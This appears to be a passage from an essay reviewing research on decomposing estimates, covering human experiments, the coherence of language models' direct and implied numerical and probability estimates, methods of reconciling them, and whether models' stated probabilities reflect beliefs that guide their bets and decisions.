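Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) tested decomposition on people in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They gave 151 students in three groups either direct questions or the parts of the same questions. To estimate American tobacco production, for example, students given the parts estimated the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, the number of cigarettes each smoker had per day, and so on. The people who wrote the decompositions did not know the true answers. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment measured accuracy but not coherence.

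The table shows the median error in the two groups that answered all five questions, with about 25 students per version. An error of 5 means the estimate was five times too high or too low.

| Question | True value | Group 2, direct | Group 2, decomposed | Group 3, direct | Group 3, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
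| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831 | 148 | 351 | 185 |

Decomposition did worse in one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine, counting the first group, which answered only the three middle questions. It also prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

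The results fit the variance condition. Students already had a good idea of the number of families, so estimating the parts could add little. They knew almost nothing about the postcards, and decomposition helped most there, although the typical estimate was still off by a factor of more than 100. *Judgmental Decomposition*, a later paper on when the method works, attributes to a 1988 study by MacGregor and colleagues the same conclusion that decomposition is especially effective for uncertain quantities.

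Students who answered the direct questions were free to break them down themselves, but few wrote any calculations. In a side test, 11 students who made their own decompositions did worse than 11 who were given one, though the differences were not significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, found that people can learn to build complete and useful decompositions for checking an estimate, but that wrong facts in the parts could seriously bias the result. A person with a sound impression of the total and a false belief about one part is therefore better off estimating the total directly.

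Decomposition has also helped people estimate probabilities. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* describes two experiments in which business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from conditional ones were more accurate than direct answers, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. The paper's explanation is that the calculation reduces random errors and makes extreme probabilities less common. Decomposition gave the language models in Potash's test no such general advantage, since their implied estimates were closer to the exact value in fewer than half of comparisons.

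In the preprint *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026) had 240 people answer estimation questions alone and then discuss some of them in online groups of four. Half of the groups first watched a video with instructions to break the problem into parts, and the other half watched one with instructions to share their initial estimates and combine them.

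One question was how many steps the internal staircase of the Buenos Aires Obelisk has (the true number is 206). In an example of decomposition, a group compares the Obelisk to a building of 20 floors with 15 steps each, calculates 300, decides that this is too many and settles on 250.

The groups that decomposed had errors about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (p = 0.04). Their joint answer was closer to the truth than 73% of their members' initial estimates, compared with 63% in the other groups.

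In a further experiment, all 160 participants were told to decompose the questions, but half worked alone and half in groups. Errors fell by 0.69 standard deviations on questions discussed in groups and by 0.28 on questions worked through alone. On questions that participants only answered a second time, errors fell by at most 0.08. The people working alone are the closest parallel to a single model, but some of their improvement may come from thinking longer, because nobody spent the same time on a question without decomposing it.

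### Small models and shared errors

Combining several people's estimates works well because their errors partly cancel. Combining answers from the same model helps much less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, averaging 30 copies of a model reduced error by 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers to each question had been independent and unbiased.

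When answers have correlated errors, a formula gives the number of independent answers they are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

The median correlation across questions between two answers from the same model was 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and thirty were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than copies of the most accurate model.

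These correlations are between answers to the same question, but the variance condition depends on how strongly a model's errors on different factors correlate, which the study did not measure.

It did test whether different ways of decomposing a question lead to different errors. One set of prompts gave each model in a team one of these strategies:

- scale down from a large total
- scale up from a single person or object
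- multiply a rate by a duration
- combine lengths, areas, volumes or densities
- adjust a familiar quantity of the same kind
- take the geometric midpoint of a lower and an upper bound.

The average error changed by only −0.013 orders of magnitude, with an interval from −0.091 to +0.067. We can learn little about the strategies from this result, because the strategy each model received depended on the model, so the two effects can't be separated. The prompts behind the statistically uncertain 4.6% improvement rotated among the models from question to question. Under one of them, the model had to label every quantity as known or bounded, and restructure the estimate if it could not bound a quantity. The rotating prompts produced a 10% reduction in the part of the error that all answers to a question share.

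The error grew by another 0.28 orders of magnitude when the researchers added a list of constants, such as the world's population and the density of steel, to the prompt that left the multiplication to a calculator. The list was the same for every question. Looking up the specific factors each question needs might work better, but the study did not try this. Current frontier models that reason before they answer may benefit more from decomposition than the small models in this study.

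### What a gap shows without an answer key

The gap is the direct estimate's error minus the implied estimate's error, because the true value cancels out. It follows that

size of the gap ≤ size of the direct error + size of the implied error.

The gap between 150 and 240 million haircuts is −0.20. Whatever the true number is, the sizes of the two errors add up to at least 0.20, so at least one answer is off by a factor of 1.26 or more. If the true number is 200 million, the errors are −0.12 and +0.08, and their sizes add up to exactly 0.20. If it is 600 million, the errors are −0.60 and −0.40, and their sizes add up to 1.00, which is much larger than the gap.

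A tenfold gap between the model's direct answer and the implied estimate means that at least one of them is off by a factor of 3.2 or more. This holds even if the formula is wrong, though the mistake may then lie in the formula and not in any of the model's answers.

A small gap between the direct and implied estimates does not guarantee that either is accurate, because both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose each is typically off by a factor of ten and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of the gap is then √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45 orders of magnitude, so the two estimates typically differ by a factor of only 2.8.

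Agreement can also increase with little gain in accuracy. In the study of small models, teams of five copies of the same model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice. The spread of answers within teams fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with the same number on at least half of the questions. But the average error, with very large errors capped, fell from 2.25 to 2.23 orders of magnitude. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved about as much.

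### Asking again, averaging or choosing

A gap may be due to noise, so the easiest response is to ask again. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. The median of several sampled answers was consistently more accurate than their mean, the most frequent answer, or the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

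This seems to contradict the 1.7% improvement from 30 copies, but the study of small models also used 15 of these guessing questions. One model's error on them fell by 22%, although the median reduction was 2.1%. Errors in answers to the same question were also less correlated on this set, at 0.76 instead of 0.91. Asking again is therefore most useful when a model's replies vary widely, which a researcher can see without knowing the correct answer. If the replies are close together and the gap remains, more repetitions won't close it.

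Averaging the direct and implied estimates is a cautious option. On the logarithmic scale, the average of 150 million and 240 million is their geometric mean, about 190 million. On that scale, the average's error can't be larger than the average size of the two estimates' errors, and it is smaller if the truth lies between the two estimates.

Giving the more accurate answer more weight improves the average. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances. With typical errors of a factor of 3 for the direct estimate and 2 for the implied one, the weights are 29% and 71%, which gives 209 million haircuts. This average is typically off by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.9 for equal weights and 2.0 for the implied estimate alone. The extra accuracy is small, and finding the right weights requires similar questions with known answers.

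Such questions can also show whether to rely on one method alone. When none are available, the experiments with people suggest relying on the implied estimate if the total is unfamiliar and the parts are familiar. Which method to prefer also depends on the task. For population shares, Wolf and colleagues found that estimates built from subgroups were often more accurate.

A user can sometimes judge which answer is wrong by calculating what each sub-estimate would have to be for the result to match the direct answer. A direct answer of 150 million haircuts, for example, would require the average person to have 3.75 a year instead of six. If a survey contradicts that value, the user learns more than they would by averaging the two answers.

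### Adjusting all the answers to fit

A program can also change all the answers just enough to satisfy the formula, rather than replacing only the final number. It chooses the coherent set of numbers closest to the original answers, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. On the logarithmic scale, this raises the direct estimate of 150 million haircuts to 175 million and lowers the sub-estimates from six to 5.1 and from 0.8 to 0.68. The product is then also 175 million, apart from rounding. Each number changes by the same ratio because the method treats them as equally reliable. If the researcher knows one is more reliable, the program can change it less.

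*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) applies this method to systems that divide a question among several models. In one example, four models each estimated the probability that the largest American AI stock-market launch of 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no model had this information, and the probabilities added up to 250%. Subtracting 37.5 percentage points from each would make them coherent, provided none fell below zero.

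The main test used 1,876 sets of related forecasting questions and four mid-sized models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Kotawala made each model's own answers coherent, then drew the answer to each question from a randomly chosen model. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of the sets of exclusive outcomes and 66% of the pairs of opposites.

With four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 98% of the sets of mutually exclusive outcomes were incoherent, although the average deviation was 39% smaller. Differences between models caused only part of the deviation, since 22% to 60% of it remained when all four sets of answers came from separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5.

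Kotawala compared the mathematical adjustment with three more obvious fixes. The deviation in the table is the distance from the nearest coherent set of probabilities. For four exclusive outcomes, a deviation of 0.2 means that the probabilities add up to 60% or 140%.

| Fix | Average deviation | Sets still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each model web search results | 0.283 | 87% |
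| Tell each model about the other outcomes | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another model reconcile the answers | 0.028 | 15% |
| Adjust the answers mathematically | 0 | 0% |

Web search did not help on the 30 sets where Kotawala tried it, and the average deviation rose from 0.260 to 0.283. The other two fixes helped on average but made some sets worse, mostly ones that had been nearly coherent. The comparison gives the mathematical adjustment an advantage, because the program received the rules explicitly while the models had to infer them from text. A strong reasoning model that could query the others repeatedly also reached complete coherence, but it needed almost seven times as many calls.

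The adjustment always reduces the deviation to zero by construction, so its effect on accuracy is the more important result. On 1,770 sets with known outcomes, it improved the Brier score by 0.018 on average. That exact figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports the improvement for each of the four kinds of question, and none is above 0.014. Most of the benefit came from the quarter of sets with the largest deviations, where the score improved by 0.054. The more coherent half gained nothing, which may help explain why Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they repaired forecasts.

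Forcing answers to agree can spread an error from a wrong answer to a right one. Suppose the true probabilities that two parties win an election are 60% and 40%, but a system gives both 60%. Adjusting the answers to sum to 100% lowers each to 50%, so the first answer, which was right, is now wrong by ten percentage points.

The adjustment reduces the total squared error from 0² + 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Kotawala's mathematical results show that if the true probabilities obey the rule, the adjustment always reduces the total squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes. The estimates improve as a set, but someone who needs only the first party's chances is worse off, because the error in that estimate rises from 0 to 0.1.

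The guarantee also requires the rule to be correct. The original haircut formula includes haircuts at home, so it would pull a perfectly accurate direct estimate upwards and could increase the total error. Kotawala found a possible case of this in questions about whether at least one of two events happens. Some recorded outcomes broke the rule, and the adjustment worsened the Brier score on these questions by 0.003, though this could be chance.

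### Training against inconsistency

Developers could also train a model so that gaps do not arise. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for LawZero's Scientist AI. Its predictor should learn the probability that follows, by the rules of probability, from the evidence and starting assumptions.

For example, the predictor can immediately estimate how likely a mathematical conjecture is to be true. Alternatively, a second component, the explainer, proposes a proof sketch. The predictor then estimates how likely the sketch is to be correct, and how likely the conjecture is to be true if the sketch is correct. Averaging over several such explanations gives the implied estimate. Bengio and colleagues expect the immediate answers to be "potentially incoherent" and include the explanations partly to improve coherence.

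During training, the predictor adjusts its probabilities for explanations as well as final answers. The training objective penalises the inconsistent probabilities that result when an explanation sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion.

The objection about spreading errors applies here too, since a model could remove a penalty for inconsistency by changing its correct answer to match its wrong one. But the design aims for more than consistency. Its objective measures how far the predictor is from the probabilities that the evidence supports, and Potash notes that only those probabilities minimise the objective. A consistent set of false answers should therefore still score worse than the right one.

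This reply applies only to a predictor that has reached the minimum. Before then, a model might still reduce an inconsistency by changing the wrong number. Bengio and colleagues also assume enough computation in their argument for accuracy, and they accept that the target probabilities can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the starting assumptions are bad. They support the design with formal arguments and leave important steps, such as converting ordinary text into suitable training data, as requirements for a future system.

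Once a program or training method has made the answers agree, users can no longer tell from the gap that at least one of them is wrong. Kotawala cautions that adjusted probabilities may be confidently wrong on exactly the questions where the original answers disagreed most, and recommends reporting the original deviation alongside calibration tests.

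## Why the answers diverge, and what this says about belief

With a correct formula and many rewordings, the model in the haircut example still gives 150 million directly and 240 million through its sub-estimates. Averaging the two answers, or adjusting them until they agree, does not explain why they differ. At least four mechanisms could make such answers differ, and they predict different patterns of gaps.

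### Facts learned separately

A model learns by predicting text. One document may give the national number of haircuts, and another may give the number per person from a different survey. Nothing in this training requires the two numbers to be consistent, so the model can learn both and repeat whichever one fits the question.

Gaps of this kind should persist when the questions are reworded, differ in size and direction from topic to topic, and shrink when both numbers appear in the same conversation. Wolfram and Schein found part of this pattern in GPT-4o, whose mistakes were stable when questions were reworded but not across different kinds of question. A direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would be to train a model on invented documents, some with a total and others with parts that don't match it, and see whether it repeats both.

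Separately learned facts can't explain the gaps that Potash found, because the publishers and newspapers in those questions were fictional. The models had no stored facts about them, yet four of the seven were persistently incoherent.

### Surface cues

A model may have the right numbers but base its answer on some other cue. If so, changing the cue should change the answer but not the sub-estimates. Lehmann and colleagues found this when they asked which of two rivers or cities was larger, since swapping the names often reversed a small model's choice. Most choices matched the model's own numbers, the cues, or both, which leaves little room for other influences.

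An open question about haircuts has no first-named option, but it can contain other cues. In Jhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B's direct estimates shifted almost in full proportion to a random number in the prompt. Cues are less likely to explain the gaps in models that reason before they answer. Reasoning largely removed the effect of cues in the larger Qwen3 models, but some models in Potash's test had persistent gaps even when they reasoned at length.

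### Knowledge of the parts that doesn't reach the whole

A model might know a lot about city dwellers and country people, or about men and women, and still answer a question about the whole population from a vague impression. If so, the estimate implied by its answers about the groups should be more accurate than its direct estimate, and prompting it to consider the groups first should move the direct estimate towards the implied one. If the model instead learned facts about the groups and the whole population separately, there would be no reason to expect either estimate to be more accurate.

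Wolf and colleagues' population trees support this explanation, because estimates built from subgroups often matched human data better. Potash's results mostly don't support it, because the implied estimate was closer to the truth in fewer than half of comparisons for every model. The mechanism may therefore matter when models estimate public opinion, but much less for problems they can calculate.

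### Judgment from a few mental samples

Someone who wants to know how likely rain is might imagine a few similar days and count the rainy ones. Five dry days in a row would suggest a probability of zero, which is too extreme, so it makes sense to pull the result towards 50%. The Bayesian Sampler, a 2020 theory of human judgment, describes people's answers this way. In its simplest form,

average answer = (N × p + β) / (N + 2β),

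where p is the underlying probability, N is the number of samples, and β is the strength of the pull. With ten samples and β = 1, an underlying 20% becomes 25%, 40% becomes 41.7%, and 60% becomes 58.3%.

These answers break the rules of probability in a predictable way. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Underlying probabilities of 40%, 20% and 60% obey the rule, but the answers give 41.7 + 25 − 58.3, which is 8.3 percentage points too high. Every answer contains the same constant, β / (N + 2β), which is 8.3 points here. The total is off by that constant for each plus term without a matching minus term. The identity P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0 has two plus terms and two minus terms, so the constants cancel.

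Costello and Watts used such identities to study people in 2014. In human experiments, balanced identities average near zero, those with one extra plus term are positive, and those with two are about twice as far from zero.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave the same test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about political and social change, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by 2025. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for the single events and for combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". The models had to reply with only a number.

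All four models showed the human pattern. The larger model in each family deviated less, but none was fully coherent. Across five repetitions of each question, answers varied most when they averaged near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, as the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

The pattern alone is weak evidence for sampling. A model that answers 50% to everything would produce it too, with deviations of 50 and 100 points. Costello and Watts also have a rival theory, in which people draw samples but sometimes misread them. If they misread one sample in 12, 40% becomes 0.4 × 11/12 + 0.6 × 1/12, which is again 41.7%.

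Zhu and Griffiths accept that their results don't separate the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is equivalent to inferring a hidden cause by Bayes' rule. One assumption is that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for the tokens in a sentence. The link to sampling is therefore a conjecture, and it concerns models that are now several generations old.

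### What the directions of error count against

Sampling predicts that the model's direct answer to one of Potash's combined claims will be higher than the answer its sub-questions imply, provided the model gives the whole claim no chance when the first part is false. For the claim about the fictional publisher, with ten samples and β = 1, the exact values of 48.7% and 93.9% for the sub-questions would become 48.9% and 86.6%, which imply 42.4%. The exact 45.7% for the whole claim would become 46.4%, which is 0.17 log-odds higher. More samples or a smaller β would change the size of this gap but not its sign.

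Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap on the numerical version of these claims was indeed positive, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's average gap on the verbal version was negative. The comparison is imperfect because these averages also include splits by whether a source is careful, for which sampling predicts small gaps in either direction. Still, the opposite signs count against any mechanism that shifts all models' gaps in the same direction, including sampling and a general tendency to overrate combinations of events.

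Even within one model, the common direction accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent gap, except in GLM 5.3, where it accounts for about 40% of a small total.

This pattern is compatible with facts learned separately and with surface cues, because neither explanation predicts that the gaps share a direction. If knowledge doesn't reach the whole, the gaps could also have either sign, but the direct answer should be the worse one. It was worse in Gemini's large gaps but not in Haiku's or DeepSeek's. Sampling could still contribute when a model answers without reasoning, which is how Zhu and Griffiths tested it. None of the four explanations covers a repeated calculation mistake, which may have caused DeepSeek's gaps.

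### Three views of what the model believes

If a belief is just a stable disposition to give a particular answer, a model that accepts the formula but shows a persistent gap has inconsistent beliefs by definition. A more demanding notion of belief allows at least three interpretations of the 150 and 240 million.

One view is that the model has a single belief and reports it badly. In the Bayesian Sampler, for example, the underlying probabilities are coherent and only the answers deviate. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this view by inferring one hidden number from many of a model's answers. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference. In weak models, the stated probability did much worse, and the inferred belief was less closely related to what the models did. However, their method assumes one hidden number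 for each case, so its success shows that one number summarises the responses well but doesn't show that the model contains such a number.

On another view, the model has several dispositions that depend on the context. A question about the whole country triggers one, a question about a single person triggers another, and neither is its real belief. If so, more careful questioning would not uncover a single estimate behind both answers.

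The third view is that a model's stated numbers are beliefs only if they also guide its choices. A model might write "30%" because that is how such questions are usually answered, and then make decisions on some other basis. Comparing more stated numbers can't show whether those numbers guide the model's choices.

### Coherence as a condition of belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, it should be coherent, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

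They give three arguments for coherence. First, theories of rational belief require degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis hold that having beliefs at all requires some coherence. Second, coherence matters for measurement, since a method that finds a strong belief that Paris is in France should find an equally strong disbelief that it isn't. Third, coherence lets an observer treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a model affirmed that seven is larger than two but denied that two is smaller than or equal to seven, it would be unclear what it believed.

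Herrmann and Levinstein encountered this measurement problem in earlier work, when they examined a method meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model takes a sentence to be true. The method was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to 40% to 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It had apparently detected something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

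One reply is that people are incoherent too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. If someone gave both haircut figures in a quiz, we would normally say they had failed to connect two beliefs. Yamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the human participants failed a basic consistency test because the beliefs they reported changed with the task. Herrmann and Levinstein accept the point and treat coherence as a matter of degree. People are coherent enough that it is useful to talk about their beliefs, and the same could be true of a model.

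A single twofold gap therefore doesn't show that a model has no beliefs about haircuts. Widespread large gaps would make it less useful to talk about the model's beliefs, though there is no agreed threshold. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that a model might track the truth using different mechanisms for different kinds of sentence. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single internal representation of them. This resembles the view that the model has several dispositions. They cite weak evidence for this from a study of statements about cities, in which the internal pattern that distinguished true from false differed between positive and negative statements.

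Coherence alone can't establish belief either. A representation of what most Westerners believe could produce answers almost as coherent as a representation of what is true, so Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the representation affect what the model does.

### Bets and updates

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models bet in line with their stated probabilities. They used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for an event, either in words or through its token probabilities. They then told the model the market's probability and asked which side to bet on and how much of $100 to bet.

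Suppose a model estimates that an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market price implies 45%, so the model should bet on the event. If it is told to maximise expected money, it should bet its full $100. If it is told to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses, it should bet (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) of its capital, or about $27.

No model in any setting bet on the side that matched its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and some, including the GPT models, usually chose the wrong side. When the goal was to maximize the logarithm of money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. Lack of skill doesn't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount when given a fair coin and a market price of 25% or 75% for heads.

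Some mismatches may be noise. The betting prompt asks the model to form a new estimate, and if its first estimate was close to the market's, a small change can put the new one on the other side. But random bets would match about half the time, so noise alone doesn't explain a rate below that. The direction of the bets was stable, with a correlation of 85% to 90% between the two goals. This looks more like two stable dispositions, one for stating a probability and one for betting, than one belief with random errors.

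Herrmann and Levinstein are sceptical of bets as evidence of belief. People's bets reveal what they believe because they want the money, but a model can't receive a payment and might not care about one. Pal and colleagues partly avoid this problem by stating the goal in the prompt, so that there is a correct bet for any given belief.

Another experiment, which also compared direct and implied estimates, used 767 patient records to test whether models update by Bayes' rule. A model saw some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and gave a probability of diabetes. It then saw the remaining measurements and gave a new probability. Separately, Pal and colleagues asked the model how likely those remaining measurements were with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate the new probability implied by Bayes' rule.

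The mean squared difference between the two was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 to 0.25 for the other models. Taking square roots gives typical differences of 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study's abstract reports a maximum average difference of 30%, which can be compatible with these figures because squaring gives more weight to the largest differences.

For every model except GPT-4o, the probability given after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the one given after seeing only some of them, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible use of evidence. However, the probabilities came from the tokens for "true" and "false", because the models often refused to state a percentage. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of extracting confidence may cause some of the inconsistencies they found.

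### Medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues' test did not require assumptions about a model's preferences. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. In one conversation, a model gave the probability of a condition. In a separate one, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

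One of their tests checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses to decide. Suppose a doctor gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of having a disease, but diagnoses it mainly in those who turn out to have it. Her diagnoses must draw on information missing from her estimates. None of the 16 combinations of model and task fully passed this test, but the violations were often small. Adding the true condition to the stated probability improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 5% in nine combinations, and by 23% in the worst.

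This result shows that the stated number is not exactly the belief behind the decision, but the model could still have a single belief. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model based its decisions on a stable belief and reported that belief with this much noise, its decisions would also contain information missing from the stated probabilities.

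A second test checks whether a higher stated probability makes a positive diagnosis more likely. When the choice was between diagnosing a condition and ruling it out, 15 of the 16 combinations had no significant violations, and the other, Llama on diabetes, failed in half of the comparisons. Decisions to defer were less orderly, except in GPT-5 with high reasoning, which had no violations.

A belief should also stay the same when only the purpose of the question changes. The table shows how far the stated probabilities moved, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

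| Model | Same prompt repeated | Told that squared error will be scored | Told to reason by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 | 27 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, announcing a scoring rule changed the answers no more than repeating the question did. Llama's answers changed by about twice as much, although the rule contains no information about the patient.

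Yamin and colleagues also used the law of total probability to check the models' estimates. They split cases by a patient attribute that the first prompt left out, then compared each model's original estimate with the weighted average of its estimates for the subgroups. The gap between the two was typically much larger for the language models than for a simple statistical model trained on the data. Models that were more coherent on this test did not reliably make decisions that fit their stated probabilities better.

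### Stated answers and text completions

An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024), gave open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2 an unfinished description of a fair die that "lands on face" and recorded the probability of each number as the next token. The researchers called these probabilities the model's "revealed belief" and compared them with its answer to a multiple-choice question about the die.

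Many of the larger models correctly stated that each face of a die has the same probability, but their completions favoured 1. When models completed a random choice between equally likely options, they tended to favour the first, and Llama 3 70B favoured "left" over "right" by more than word order could explain. The completions were sometimes more accurate than the stated answers. When the text said that a roll was even, the completions gave odd numbers almost no probability, while many models got the multiple-choice question wrong.

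Calling these completions beliefs is questionable. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability of a text is not the probability of an event. If 10% of people thought the Earth was flat, a model that imitated them might complete one in ten sentences about the Earth's shape that way, but a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give a flat Earth a 10% chance. Writers also tend to mention the unusual. A model could predict that stories about dice often feature a 1 and still correctly state that the chance of rolling a 1 is one in six.

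### What choices add to a decomposition test

A decomposition test only compares a model's stated numbers with one another. To find out which number the model acts on, if either, a researcher can give it a choice that depends on the number. In the haircut example, the researcher could tell the model that a company supplies every hairdresser in the country with one disposable neck strip per haircut, and wants to build a factory only if demand will fill it. The researcher would then ask, in new conversations, whether the company should build the factory, varying its capacity from 100 million to 300 million strips a year.

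If the model stops recommending the factory at about 150 million, its direct estimate guides the advice. If it stops at about 240 million, the number implied by its sub-estimates guides the advice, even though the model never gives that number when asked. If the limit moves when the prompt describes individual customers instead of the national market, that would suggest the model has several dispositions. If there is no stable limit, neither number is much of a belief, in the sense that a belief must guide choices.

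Such a test needs the same precautions as the original comparison. A reasoning model may also base its advice on an estimate it made only for that conversation.
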